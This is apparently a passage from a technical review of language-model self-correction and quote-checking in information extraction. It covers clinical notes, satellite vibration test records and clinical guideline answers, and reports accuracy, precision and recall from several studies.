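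This check also differs from pruning in Gero and colleagues' method because it makes the final answer agree with reasoning the model has already written out, so it catches slips in the last step. If the model misread the note in its reasoning, going through that reasoning again may not help. A check inside one prompt may have worked here because the model wrote out its reasoning. The examples showed every step written down, and the merged prompt may not have made the model do this.

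### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Gero and colleagues justify their method on the grounds that verifying an answer is often much easier than generating it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) object by asking why a model that can recognise the right answer doesn't give it the first time.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" tested models that answered a question, reviewed their answer, and then answered again using that review. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where the wrong options often looked plausible. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Earlier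 studies had reported gains, but some of them had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

The wording of the review prompt also affected accuracy, which is relevant to the doubt-raising questions in ChatExtract. Llama 2 answered 62.0 per cent of the mathematics problems correctly before review. Its score fell to 43.5 per cent after a prompt to report any serious problems in an answer that might be right or wrong, but only to 58.0 per cent after a prompt to verify the answer and explain.

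Some simple arithmetic shows why a good first answer is hard to improve. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy rises only if

*f*(1 − *a*) > *ba*, or equivalently *f*/*b* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

When 95.5 per cent of first answers are right, the review improves accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than 21 times the share of right answers it spoils. When 42 per cent are right, it can help even if the share it spoils is somewhat larger than the share it fixes. This may partly explain why GPT-4 gained so much more on trial arms than on medication names, although F1 is not the same as accuracy.

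Huang and colleagues also found that some gains from self-correction were due to a poor first prompt. In one published experiment, a model had to write text containing a given set of words, and self-correction raised its score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements clearly at the start, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1. Gero and colleagues' merged prompt is a direct test for this problem. Moving the instructions to the start did not reproduce the gain, so their method passes the test.

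It has not passed Huang and colleagues' other test, which compares methods using the same number of model responses. When they had copies of a model debate mathematics problems, nine responses produced this way scored 83.0 per cent, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2 per cent.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a survey of the field up to May 2024. Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompts alone on general tasks. They found exceptions where an answer splits into parts that can be checked one at a time. For example, checking one politician's birthplace is easier than naming politicians born in New York without error. A list of medications can also be checked item by item, so extraction looks like one of the exceptions. However, Kamoi and colleagues mention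 Gero and colleagues' work only in a list of applications and do not assess it.

Extraction has another advantage over the mathematics problems: the evidence is in the document. The model already had the document during the first pass, so the second pass adds no new information, but a quote shortens what the model has to read. When pruning, the model only judges one item against one sentence, which is easier than extracting. Quotes help little with omissions, because the model must search the whole note again to find what is missing.

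A model that checks its own evidence may still repeat its mistakes. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models with their earlier hallucinations in context tend to repeat them. Having the model answer questions that check its draft, without the draft in context, improved results on all three tasks in the study. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses the same separation in training, with examples in which the model answers a checking question independently of its first answer.

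It is unclear whether hiding the draft would help extraction. The model had to answer those checking questions from memory, but it can check an extraction against the document. Also, when Polak and Morgan started a new conversation for each ChatExtract prompt, GPT-3.5 rejected more correct values.

A short quote gives the model a good chance to notice a negation it overlooked in a long note, but it won't help if the model misunderstands the words. Doctors write "r/o" for "rule out", and a model that takes "r/o pneumonia" as a diagnosis of pneumonia is likely to do so in both calls. In *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026) handled such cases by discarding extractions that contained "r/o" or similar phrases, and gave some of the remaining doubtful ones to a larger second model.

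### Clinical tests from 2026

*VERGE* is a larger test of using the same model to find and check evidence. Llama 3.1 (8B) reads a note and decides whether it documents each of six bowel-related symptoms and a family history of colorectal cancer. The same model then judges whether the quoted evidence supports each positive finding and reconsiders the findings that fail, for up to five rounds. A clinician had labelled 4,033 note-finding pairs, 702 of them positive.

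| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 0.764 | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| With checking and revision | 0.849 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

False positives fell from about 153 to 88, while correct positives fell by only about two. The 95 per cent interval for the gain in precision is 5.7 to 11.2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

The checks changed 133 labels, correcting 98 and making 35 wrong. Nearly half of the corrections were for rectal pain, where fewer than half of the first-pass positives had been right. For diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss, first-pass precision was already about 0.9, and the checks corrected 7 labels and made 15 wrong. The arithmetic above predicts this pattern.

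Searching for the quote would have caught few of the problems the model flagged. Of the 367 findings it sent back, 222 failed on clinical meaning, while missing, weakly matched or absent quotes accounted for at most 67. In one case, the model had reported abdominal pain but quoted a genuine sentence about rectal bleeding. But these counts include false alarms, because 226 of the 367 findings kept their original label after review.

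The results reflect software checks as well as the model's judgement. Software matched the quotes to the note, searched for evidence against negative findings, and changed any revised positive without a matching quote to a negative. The study compared the whole loop with no loop, and did not test putting the checking instructions in the first prompt. When a different model, Ministral 3 (14B), did the checking, F1 was almost the same at 0.767, which gives no sign that Llama was especially bad at finding its own errors.

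Recovering omissions was much harder. In a side experiment, the researchers picked out 571 negative findings that the model had been uncertain about. Only 53 were actually positive. A targeted review recovered 5 of these and created 35 new false positives.

*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) found the same trade-off between precision and recall in a system that compares clinical notes with the tables in a patient's record. Removing the stage that filters out irrelevant items raised recall and lowered precision.

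Filtering does not always improve precision. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography* (2026) tested a confirmation step on reports of X-ray examinations of the heart's arteries. Ordinary software looked for a text pattern to confirm each measurement a model had extracted. The researchers expected precision to rise, but the step had very little effect, and for some models precision fell slightly.

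## Satellite test records, with quotes checked by a program

The benefit of checking quotes with ordinary software depends on the rules it applies and the kinds of errors in the extraction. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, from November 2026, scores the same extraction without requiring quotes, with a quote required for every value, and after a program has deleted the values whose quotes fail its tests.

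### The records and the check

Engineers shake satellite parts before launch to make sure they will survive it. In a sine vibration test, the shaking moves slowly through a range of frequencies. At some frequencies the structure resonates and responds far more strongly, so the engineers reduce the shaking there, which they call notching. A program that works out where to notch needs the test conditions, such as how hard to shake in each frequency band, how strong a response to allow, and which earlier runs stopped early. The researchers had previously typed these conditions into their code. In this study, two language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus, read them from the Chinese test records of a two-wing solar array.

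The schema has 76 fields: 32 numbers, 19 choices from fixed options and 25 lists. Twelve are empty in the gold record because the test records give no value for them. The other 64 contain 224 facts, counting each list item separately. Precision, recall and F1 are all calculated from these facts, and a number is correct if it is within 1 per cent of the gold value.

Each model read five versions of the records: a curated excerpt, the same excerpt in four chunks, the complete records, the excerpt with a different layout, and the excerpt with different wording and units. For comparison, the researchers wrote text patterns by hand. These patterns scored a perfect F1 on the curated excerpt but 0.126 when the layout changed, while plain extraction by either model scored at least 0.98 on every version.

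The program's generic check searches the records for the quote and compares the quote's numbers and units with the extracted value. The full check also requires quotes for certain fields to contain particular words. A quote for a value that belongs to one wing must name that wing, and a quote for a test's abort level must mention aborting. The program empties any field that fails.

### More blanks than caught errors

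The table gives F1 at each stage. The last column shows how many of the fields that the full check emptied had been correct.

| Model | Version of the records | Plain | With quotes | After generic check | After full check | Correct among emptied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Excerpt | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeek | Four chunks | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 1 of 2 |
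| DeepSeek | Complete | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeek | New layout | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | New wording and units | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen-plus | Excerpt | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen-plus | Four chunks | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.968 | 0.956 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen-plus | Complete | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.966 | 0.956 | 14 of 15 |
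| Qwen-plus | New layout | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen-plus | New wording and units | 0.993 | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 2 of 7 |

The instruction to quote raised F1 in three runs, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in four. Most of the changes are too small to mean much. A single wrong fact moves F1 by less than half a point, and repeating identical requests to Qwen-plus changed the answers in one or two of the 76 fields. The study therefore provides no evidence that asking for quotes makes a model read more accurately, but scores without the instruction were already so close to perfect that the study could hardly have detected a gain.

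After the full check, precision was 1.0 in nine of the ten runs and 0.995 in the tenth. Only Qwen-plus improved, from between 0.978 and 0.996 to 1.0. DeepSeek's precision had already been 1.0 on all five versions without quotes, and it fell to 0.995 on one version because the check deleted parts of the shaking profile, leaving the wrong number of parts.

The program's checks reduced recall, which fell as low as 0.893 for DeepSeek and 0.915 for Qwen-plus. F1 ended below plain extraction in eight of the ten runs. Of the 61 fields that the program emptied, 53 had been correct, but the models had shortened the quotes with an ellipsis or left out the part with the number. Most of the loss came from the generic check. In DeepSeek's run on the new layout, for example, F1 fell from 1.000 to 0.944 before any field-specific rule applied.

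The program thus deleted between six and seven correct fields for every wrong one. This is worthwhile only if a wrong value does at least that many times as much damage as a blank, which is plausible when the value controls how hard a machine shakes a satellite.

### A genuine quote about the wrong limit

In the most instructive error, Qwen-plus reported the response limit as the abort limit. The test records give a response limit of 65 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the engineers notch (reduce) the input wherever the structure would exceed it. The abort limit is the level at which the equipment stops the test. The records never give a number for it, but they mention that measuring points with a response limit had triggered emergency stops. Qwen-plus inferred from this that the abort limit was also 65 g, and its plain extraction contained that value for all five versions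 of the records. Files from the test equipment show abort lines at 81.83 g and 129.69 g.

When Qwen-plus had to give quotes, the error disappeared from three versions. On the excerpt and the complete records, it still entered 65 g and quoted a sentence containing "65 g". The generic check accepted the quote because the sentence was in the records and its number and unit matched the value. Only a rule requiring the quote to mention aborting removed the error.

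The program emptied only that field in the excerpt, and the resulting record was perfect. In the complete records, it removed the same error but also 14 correct values, and F1 fell from 0.998 to 0.956.

The researchers finalised the field-specific rules after inspecting the errors in these same outputs, and they call the resulting scores optimistic. Someone working with a new kind of document can write such rules only after an expert has predicted which fields a model will confuse or found the confusion in its output. The full check therefore requires reading a sample of outputs closely and repeating this work for each new schema.

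The value of 65 g counts as an error because the annotation guideline allows only explicit statements, so the gold record leaves the abort limit empty. If the guideline allowed inference, Qwen-plus would have far fewer errors, since the abort limit accounts for five of the nine wrong values in its plain extraction, not counting incomplete lists. A coding agent helped to prepare the gold record. A second agent, which had not seen it, annotated the records again and agreed on all 76 fields. This agreement shows that the gold record follows the written guideline consistently, but no human annotated the records independently.

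### Omissions and the second model

All of DeepSeek's errors in plain extraction were items missing from lists, which a quote check cannot detect. If the records describe tests along the X, Y and Z axes and a model returns only X and Y, with a genuine quote for each, both pass the check and the omission of Z goes unnoticed.

The researchers tried to close this gap by having a second model check the extraction. In one experiment, they gave each model the records and the other model's extraction and told it to flag unsupported or wrong fields. DeepSeek flagged five of Qwen-plus's seven errors and raised no false alarms. Qwen-plus missed both of DeepSeek's errors and flagged 13 correct fields. For three versions of the records, it proposed the 65 g abort limit that it had wrongly extracted itself.

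Nine errors are too few to estimate how well either model checks. Still, the repeated 65 g shows that a model can carry its own misreading into its review of another model's work. Gero and colleagues' method has the same risk when one model does everything.

The researchers had better results when both models extracted the fields separately and a program compared the two records, with neither model asked to judge. The comparison reveals an item that one model omitted whenever the other model found it. This requires a second extraction, but model calls for the entire study cost about 15 US cents.

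To compare the checks on more errors, the researchers planted 19 in one of DeepSeek's extractions, 16 of them in fields that affect the notching. They moved decimal points, changed shaking levels, dropped an axis and altered the list of aborted runs. Their log of which check objected to which error gives these counts for the 16:

- comparison with the other model caught 15, missing only a limit without a unit;
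- the quote check caught 10, missing the dropped axis, three errors about repeated or aborted runs, the limit without a unit, and a preliminary sweep changed from 0.5 g to 5 g.

The count for the quote check probably overstates how well it catches real errors. The researchers changed the values but kept the original quotes, so when they altered a limit from 65 g to 56 g, the quote still contained "65 g" and comparing the numbers exposed the error. A model that misreads a sentence tends to quote that same sentence, as Qwen-plus did with the abort limit.

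Comparing models can miss an error that they share. The comparison did not flag another of the planted errors, an abort limit of 65 g added to DeepSeek's record, presumably because Qwen-plus had the same wrong value. Other checks caught the error, including a physical plausibility rule that the abort limit must be higher than the response limit.

### Twenty correct decisions

The complete system ran six checks on the models' output before the notching program used it. Besides quotes and agreement between the models, the checks covered units, physical plausibility, consistency with files from the test equipment, and whether the test conditions matched those the researchers had used to train a separate model of the structure's response. The run stopped if any check failed on a field the notching program needed. If a check failed on a field kept only for the record, the system flagged that field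 for an engineer.

The researchers ran this system on 20 extractions, made by two models from five versions of the records, with and without quotes. All 20 led to the same notching decisions as the gold record. The checks also stopped all 16 planted errors in the fields that mattered.

The checks helped much less than a reader might infer from "20 of 20". Without them, 16 extractions already gave identical decisions, three differed only through rounding, and one was seriously wrong. That one came from Qwen-plus on the version with new units, where the model had copied accelerations in metres per second squared into fields meant for g. This made every level 9.81 times too high, so the response limit became 637.7 g. The notching program would have reduced the shaking unnecessarily over a much wider range of frequencies, and the total excess would have been 24 per cent above that of the gold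 run.

That extraction was one of the ten made with quotes. Qwen-plus did not make this mistake in its plain extraction from the same text, and none of the ten plain extractions led to a materially wrong decision, so the checks had no serious error to repair in them. The only dangerous error in the experiment appeared when the prompt asked for quotes. The instruction to copy text word for word may also have led the model to copy the text's units, but one case cannot establish that cause.

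The system repaired this error by asking Qwen-plus again for the failed fields, showing it only the relevant chunk and telling it that the earlier quotes had failed. The new answer was in g and passed. To avoid discarding good values, the researchers had added this retry and a rule that accepts shortened quotes if every fragment occurs in the records in the right order. They tested both on three versions of the records that they had not used to design them. In the strictest setting, where a failed quote stops the run, the retry and the rule reduced the number of correct extractions stopped from four to one.

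The quote check played only a small part in the final result. The default setting relied on agreement between the models and used the quotes only when the models disagreed or no second model was available. A stricter setting, which rejected any field that failed either check, blocked 4 of 23 correct extractions because their quotes were incomplete. A lenient setting accepted a field if either its quote or the other model supported it. Without the equipment files as a further check, it let through two planted errors (the dropped axis and a missing aborted run).

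The system could also make correct decisions when the record contained errors. Eight of the 20 extractions still had wrong values in fields that the notching program does not use, and seven of those eight had the 65 g abort limit. The system flagged them and continued.

All of this comes from one test campaign on one product. The researchers developed most of the checks on the same records they used to evaluate them. Another organisation's records would probably need different field rules, and might not come with measurement files to compare against.

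### When the document itself has a typing error

A check against the source can also fail when the model correctly reads a carelessly written document. Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, extracted two measures of blood flow from 1,342 Portuguese reports on the heart's arteries. Each report had ten fields, one for each measure in each of five vessel categories, and 86.4 per cent of all fields were rightly empty. The models gave no quotes, so the program checked their answers by searching for the numbers themselves.

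Across four models and three prompts, the check changed precision by at most 0.001 and lowered recall by 0.004 to 0.006, or roughly ten of the 1,820 measurements. Morgado and colleagues traced the losses to typing errors. Doctors had written ",93" for 0.93, "089" for 0.89 and "0, 75" for 0.75. The models returned the corrected numbers, which matched the gold record, but the program deleted them because it could not find them in the text.

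The check had a very different effect when software forced the model's output to fit the schema. The table shows results for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with no worked examples in the prompt. Precision and recall here measure only whether the model chose the right fields to fill. The last column gives the share of correctly chosen fields that contained the right number.

| GPT-OSS | Precision | Recall | Right number |
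|---|---|---|---|
| Free output | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.939 |
| Free output, checked | 0.870 | 0.879 | 0.939 |
| Forced format | 0.657 | 0.803 | 0.860 |
| Forced format, checked | 0.858 | 0.739 | 0.930 |

The results work out to about 240 fields that GPT-OSS with free output filled when they should have been empty. Almost all of these values passed the check, so their numbers must have appeared somewhere in the reports. Some probably belonged to a different artery. Others may be correct values missing from the gold record, since models of quite different sizes all had precision within about a point of one another.

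With the forced format, GPT-OSS wrongly filled about 760 fields, and the check reduced this to about 220. Recall fell by 6.4 points, but the scores in the last column imply that the number of fully correct values fell by only about six. Nearly all the other deletions that lowered recall removed a wrong number from the right place, so they did no harm.

The forced format had led GPT-OSS to invent numbers, even though the schema allowed "null". A search of the source is good at finding invented numbers. Llama 3 (8B) didn't benefit in the same way. With the forced format and no examples, its precision rose only from 0.837 to 0.838, while its recall fell from 0.796 to 0.777.

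### Quote checks in larger collections

The paper on BatteryLake, the collection of battery data with the quote-or-abstain rule, lacks results that should have shown how such a check performs across many sources. Zhu and colleagues write that they report calibration error, agreement between annotators, and a curve showing how the error rate changes as the system accepts more fields without review, but none of these appear in the paper. The abstract also describes 41 curated datasets, while the paper's own catalogue lists 41 registered datasets, of which 12 have passed every stage.

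*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* reports that, out of 10.8 million candidate values, the model left 37.5 per cent empty and the program rejected 9.5 per cent because it could not find the exact quote. The database column that counts these rejections has "hallucination" in its name, but nobody checked how many of the million or so rejected values were right. In the vibration study, most of the values that failed were right.

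Part of the problem is that models copy numbers more reliably than sentences. *VERDICT* (2026), which extracts data about molecules from chemistry articles, traced 98.3 per cent of 235 numbers to the source article. Of 653 passages that the model gave as evidence, only 325 shared more than 80 per cent of their eight-word sequences with the article, and 115 shared none. Deleting every value with an inexact quote would lose many good numbers in a collection like this. Searching for the numbers alone would miss some errors, because 15 of the traceable numbers were in the wrong field.

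Some projects use a looser search to keep more values. *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), which draws on meeting reports, marks a quotation as verified if the first 120 characters of each segment match, and warns that even a match does not show that the quotation supports the value. A quotation with an invented ending could pass this test. "Verified" can mean different things in different datasets, so anyone using a dataset needs to know its matching rule.

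*Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (Sharma, 2026) is more informative than BatteryLake about the accuracy of a quote check. A small model running on a laptop read physics papers and recorded which simulation settings each paper reported, giving a supporting sentence for each setting. The program accepted a sentence if all of it, or any six consecutive words of it, appeared in the paper. An expert labelled 25 papers, making 201 judgements about whether a paper reported a given setting.

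The model marked 116 settings as reported and was right about 111, a precision of 95.7 per cent. It marked another 85 as missing, but the papers did report 54 of those, so recall was 67.3 per cent. A user who trusted the blanks would have wrongly concluded that the physicists had left out those 54 settings.

Sharma credits the quote check for the high precision but did not score a run without it. The program found 93.3 per cent of the supporting sentences before deleting anything, so the check cannot have removed many claims. Precision here also measures only whether the model is right that a paper reports a setting, not whether it records the correct value. For example, the model named the correct simulation software in only 8 of 10 labelled cases.

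A second check searched the paper for each extracted number and removed 51 values, or 16.4 per cent of those it could test. Some were well-known constants that the model had apparently memorised in training and entered for unrelated materials. Searching only for the quote could have missed these errors.

At least one error got past both searches. The pipeline recorded a measurement of silicon disulphide's crystal structure as a property of pure silicon. Sharma found the mistake only by inspecting the record by hand.

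## Clinical guideline answers, with real quotes that prove too little

Searching the source for a quote cannot reveal an error like the one Sharma found by hand, where the quote is real but the extracted value is wrong. Measuring how often this happens requires judging whether each quote supports its claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifiable by Construction* for thousands of claims that fourteen language models made when answering questions about clinical guidelines.

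Models answered questions in prose, with no fixed fields and no gold record, so the results measure how well they quote but not how accurately they fill in a record.

### From claim to supporting quote

The material came from four American guidelines on preventing heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 sections, 222 in total. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the matter with a patient. A single model then chose the sections relevant to each question. All fourteen models received the same selection, so retrieval does not explain the differences between them.

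The prompt told the models to answer in two or three short sentences, and to follow every claim with the name of a section and a short passage copied from it. Software split each answer into sentences, and a language model picked out those that made a clinical claim. Each claim then went through three tests:

- A citation had to follow the claim before the next claim began.
- At least one of its quotes had to appear in the cited section. Differences in capitals, dashes and spacing did not matter, and a quote could skip text with an ellipsis.
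- A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to find that the genuine quotes supported every point of the claim. It saw the question, the claim and the quotes, but not the guideline.

The table gives the percentage of all claims that were left after each test, for seven of the models.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quote | Quotes support the whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 |
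| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 |

With prompting alone, eleven of the fourteen models attached a genuine quote to more than 90 per cent of their claims. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 were practically equal on that measure, so a verbatim check would not distinguish them, but GPT-5.4's quotes supported the whole claim twice as often as Claude Opus 5's.

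More of Claude Haiku 4.5's claims failed in the first two tests than in the third. A quarter of its claims had no citation, in some cases because the model ended with an uncited summary, and only 69 per cent of its quotes were in the cited section. Its percentages cover only 345 claims because the model often built quoted text into its own sentences, and removing the quotes left too little to count as a claim.

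### What the quotes leave out

Across all fourteen models, 7,049 claims had at least one genuine quote. The judge rated 55 per cent of these claims as fully supported, 43 per cent as partially supported, 118 as unsupported and two as contradicted. Models rarely quoted irrelevant text, but they often quoted text that supported only part of the claim and added the rest themselves.

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, starting from 12 weeks' gestation, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy). The quote includes the recommendation to counsel her, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week, so a clinician who read only the quote could not confirm it.

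Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition, and it accounts for 87 per cent of the shortfalls. In the rest, the quote addresses the point, but the claim is stronger than the quote supports. Most of these claims present a hedged recommendation as a firm one, for example by changing "may consider" to "should". Some apply advice for one group of patients to everyone, and 12 present an association as a cause.

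A record with fixed fields would probably contain fewer unsupported additions. The aspirin sentence would be split into fields for the drug, dose and starting week, each with its own quote, and a program that compares numbers would flag a starting week of 12 if its quote didn't contain that number. Overstatement would be harder to catch, because a field such as "eligible patients" holds a phrase, and comparing numbers won't show that the phrase is too broad.

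How much a gap matters depends on what is missing. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, a scoring method for veterinary answers, split each passage of an answer into single claims. A model marks each claim *i* as supported (*v*ᵢ = 1) or unsupported (*v*ᵢ = 0), and rates from 1 to 5 how much harm it could do if it were wrong (*w*ᵢ). The score for the passage is

1 − Σ *w*ᵢᵖ(1 − *v*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢᵖ, with *p* = 2.426.

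This value of *p* gives the most dangerous claims half the total weight when all five levels are equally common. Suppose the aspirin sentence has harm ratings of 5 for the dose, 4 for the starting week and 3 for the purpose. The score is 0.69 if only the starting week lacks support and 0.47 if only the dose does, though the quotes support two of the three points in both cases.

Among claims with a genuine quote, the quotes fully supported 38 per cent of Claude Opus 5's claims and 77 per cent of GPT-5.4's. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer claims, which need more evidence, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Reweighting its results to match GPT-5.4's mix of short, medium and long claims raises its figure to about 45 per cent. The amount of quoted text doesn't explain the gap either. Relative to the length of its claims, Claude Opus 5 quoted about as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose quotes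 gave full support almost twice as often.

### Evidence the models had read but not quoted

An addition that the quote doesn't support may not be a hallucination in the sense used here, because the guideline may support it in a sentence the model did not quote. To check this, Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each partly supported claim with such an addition, along with all the sections the answering model had read. They asked it to copy out passages that together supported the whole claim, and software checked that those passages were genuine.

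The search succeeded for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 claims of this kind. Including these raises the share of its claims with full support from 37.1 to 85.1 per cent. The share rises to 92.7 per cent for GPT-5.4, but only to 38.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, because so many of its claims had no genuine quote. Most of what Claude Opus 5 wrote apparently came from the guidelines or at least agreed with them, but this doesn't show whether the model used those passages to write its answer.

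The 85.1 per cent figure is less reliable than the 37.1 per cent figure because the same model searched for the evidence and decided that it was sufficient. The software tested only whether the evidence existed. Zhang and colleagues do not report that people checked these new passages, so some of them may also prove too little.

The search also did not cover claims that overstated their quotes, and Claude Opus 5 made 54 of these. Quoting more text will not fix an answer with "should" where the guideline has "may". Overstated claims are more likely than the additions to be real hallucinations.

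### The judge, the repeat runs and the prompt

Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91 per cent of the claims and the other on 89 per cent, and they agreed with each other on 91 per cent. Whenever either disagreed with the judge, the researcher was more lenient. Of the 30 claims that the judge rated partly supported, one researcher rated four as fully supported and the other rated five. If the same proportions held for all the judge's partial verdicts, the share of fully supported claims would rise from 37 per cent to between 45 and 47 for Claude Opus 5, and from 76 per cent to about 79 for GPT-5.4.

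The rates of full support changed with other judge models, but the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 remained. Among claims with a genuine quote, Grok 4.3 found full support for 30 per cent of Claude Opus 5's and 64 per cent of GPT-5.4's. With GPT-5 mini as judge, the figures were 39 and 76 per cent, close to those from DeepSeek.

People may agree less on other material. When Kartáč and colleagues had veterinarians and veterinary students judge whether excerpts supported claims, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These experts were generally stricter than the judge models, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found. A model judge's support rate therefore needs to be compared with human judgments for each new kind of document.

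Zhang and colleagues also ran every model two more times. Claude Opus 5 scored about 43 per cent in both repeats, so the published 37.1 per cent is the lowest of its three scores. GPT-5.4 scored between 75.6 and 81.3 per cent.

Changing the instructions had a larger effect. The original prompt asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage", which may have led models to leave out evidence they could have quoted. A second version required the passage to support every point of the claim. The share of claims with full support rose to 54.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2 per cent for GPT-5.4, about 13 and 10 percentage points above the average of three runs with the original prompt. Quotes became 27 per cent longer on average.

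This change is easy to make, but it did not help every model. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 13.2 to 8.3 per cent, because the share of its claims with a genuine quote dropped from 36 to 21 per cent. Even with the stricter prompt, nearly half of Claude Opus 5's claims lacked full support.

These conditions also favoured the models, because GPT-4o-mini wrote every question from a guideline section that answered it. The study therefore hardly tested whether models abstain when the source gives no answer. ChatExtract's many false values came from passages that gave no answer.

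### What a failed quote contains

A quote that fails a verbatim check may be invented or loosely copied from a real sentence. Kartáč and colleagues separated these cases. They gave six models 67 questions based on real queries to a veterinary service, with up to ten research articles per question, and told the models to support every claim with an excerpt. Software searched the articles for each excerpt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the excerpts that did not match. The table gives the results as percentages of all excerpts.

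| Model | Exact match | Ellipsis or formatting difference | Faithful paraphrase | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.6 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 87.3 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.7 | 15.8 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.0 | 14.0 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 49.7 | 12.4 | 23.4 | 14.5 |

An exact search would reject 19 per cent of GPT-5.4's excerpts, but only about one in 28 of those rejected would be fabricated. For Mistral Small 4, more than one in four would be. Most of the rejected excerpts would be sound with either model, and these sound excerpts make up about 19 per cent of all GPT-5.4's excerpts and 36 per cent of Mistral Small 4's. A program that deletes every value with a failed quote would therefore delete more values that have sound quotes with Mistral, though it would also remove many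 more fabricated quotes. Accepting ellipses and formatting differences would save most of GPT-5.4's sound quotes from rejection. For paraphrases, asking the model to quote again is safer than deleting the value, since a reworded quote can accompany a correct value.

The smallest percentages are rough because Gemini, which sorted the excerpts, including its own, made some errors. When Kartáč and colleagues checked 100 of the sorted excerpts by hand, they found that Gemini had put 89 in the right category and had recognised 84 per cent of the fabricated ones.

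### Pointing to a passage instead of writing it out

A designer can rule out fabricated quotes by having the model identify a passage and software copy the text. Character positions are a poor way to identify the passage. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which describes a system for summarising several documents, warns that models miscount them, so in that system the model copies a quote and software finds its position. Line numbers are easier, because software can print them in the text the model reads.

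*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of answering questions from British clinical guidelines. In one, the model returned the numbers of the lines that answered the question, and a program assembled the answer from those lines. In the other, the model copied the relevant sentences itself. The table compares the words of each answer with those of a reference answer.

| Guidelines and model | Method | Average words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
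|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital's, GPT-OSS (120B) | Copying | 45 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| One hospital's, GPT-OSS (120B) | Line numbers | 109 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| National, GPT-5 mini | Copying | 69 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| National, GPT-5 mini | Line numbers | 441 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.23 |

Ive and colleagues' claim that line numbers outperform copying holds only for recall. Copying had higher precision and F1 in every comparison they ran. One likely reason is that a model can add a whole line to its answer by writing a single number, which makes it easy to include too much. On the long national guidelines, the line-number answers ran to hundreds of words, while the reference answers averaged 28.

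Three clinicians among the researchers rated the 96 line-number answers from the hospital guidelines. They considered 62.5 per cent just right and found unnecessary material in 29 per cent. Only 8 per cent had a minor omission, and none had a major one. For emergency advice, that balance may be better than it looks from the F1 score. The clinicians also judged four answers irrelevant, although every word came from a guideline.

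A staged method did better on the national guidelines in some respects. The model first drafted an answer from memory, and a second call chose the guideline sentences that supported or corrected the draft. With Qwen3 (235B), recall was 0.91, against 0.85 for line numbers, and the answers were less than half as long. Precision was still only 0.42, compared with 0.65 for plain copying.

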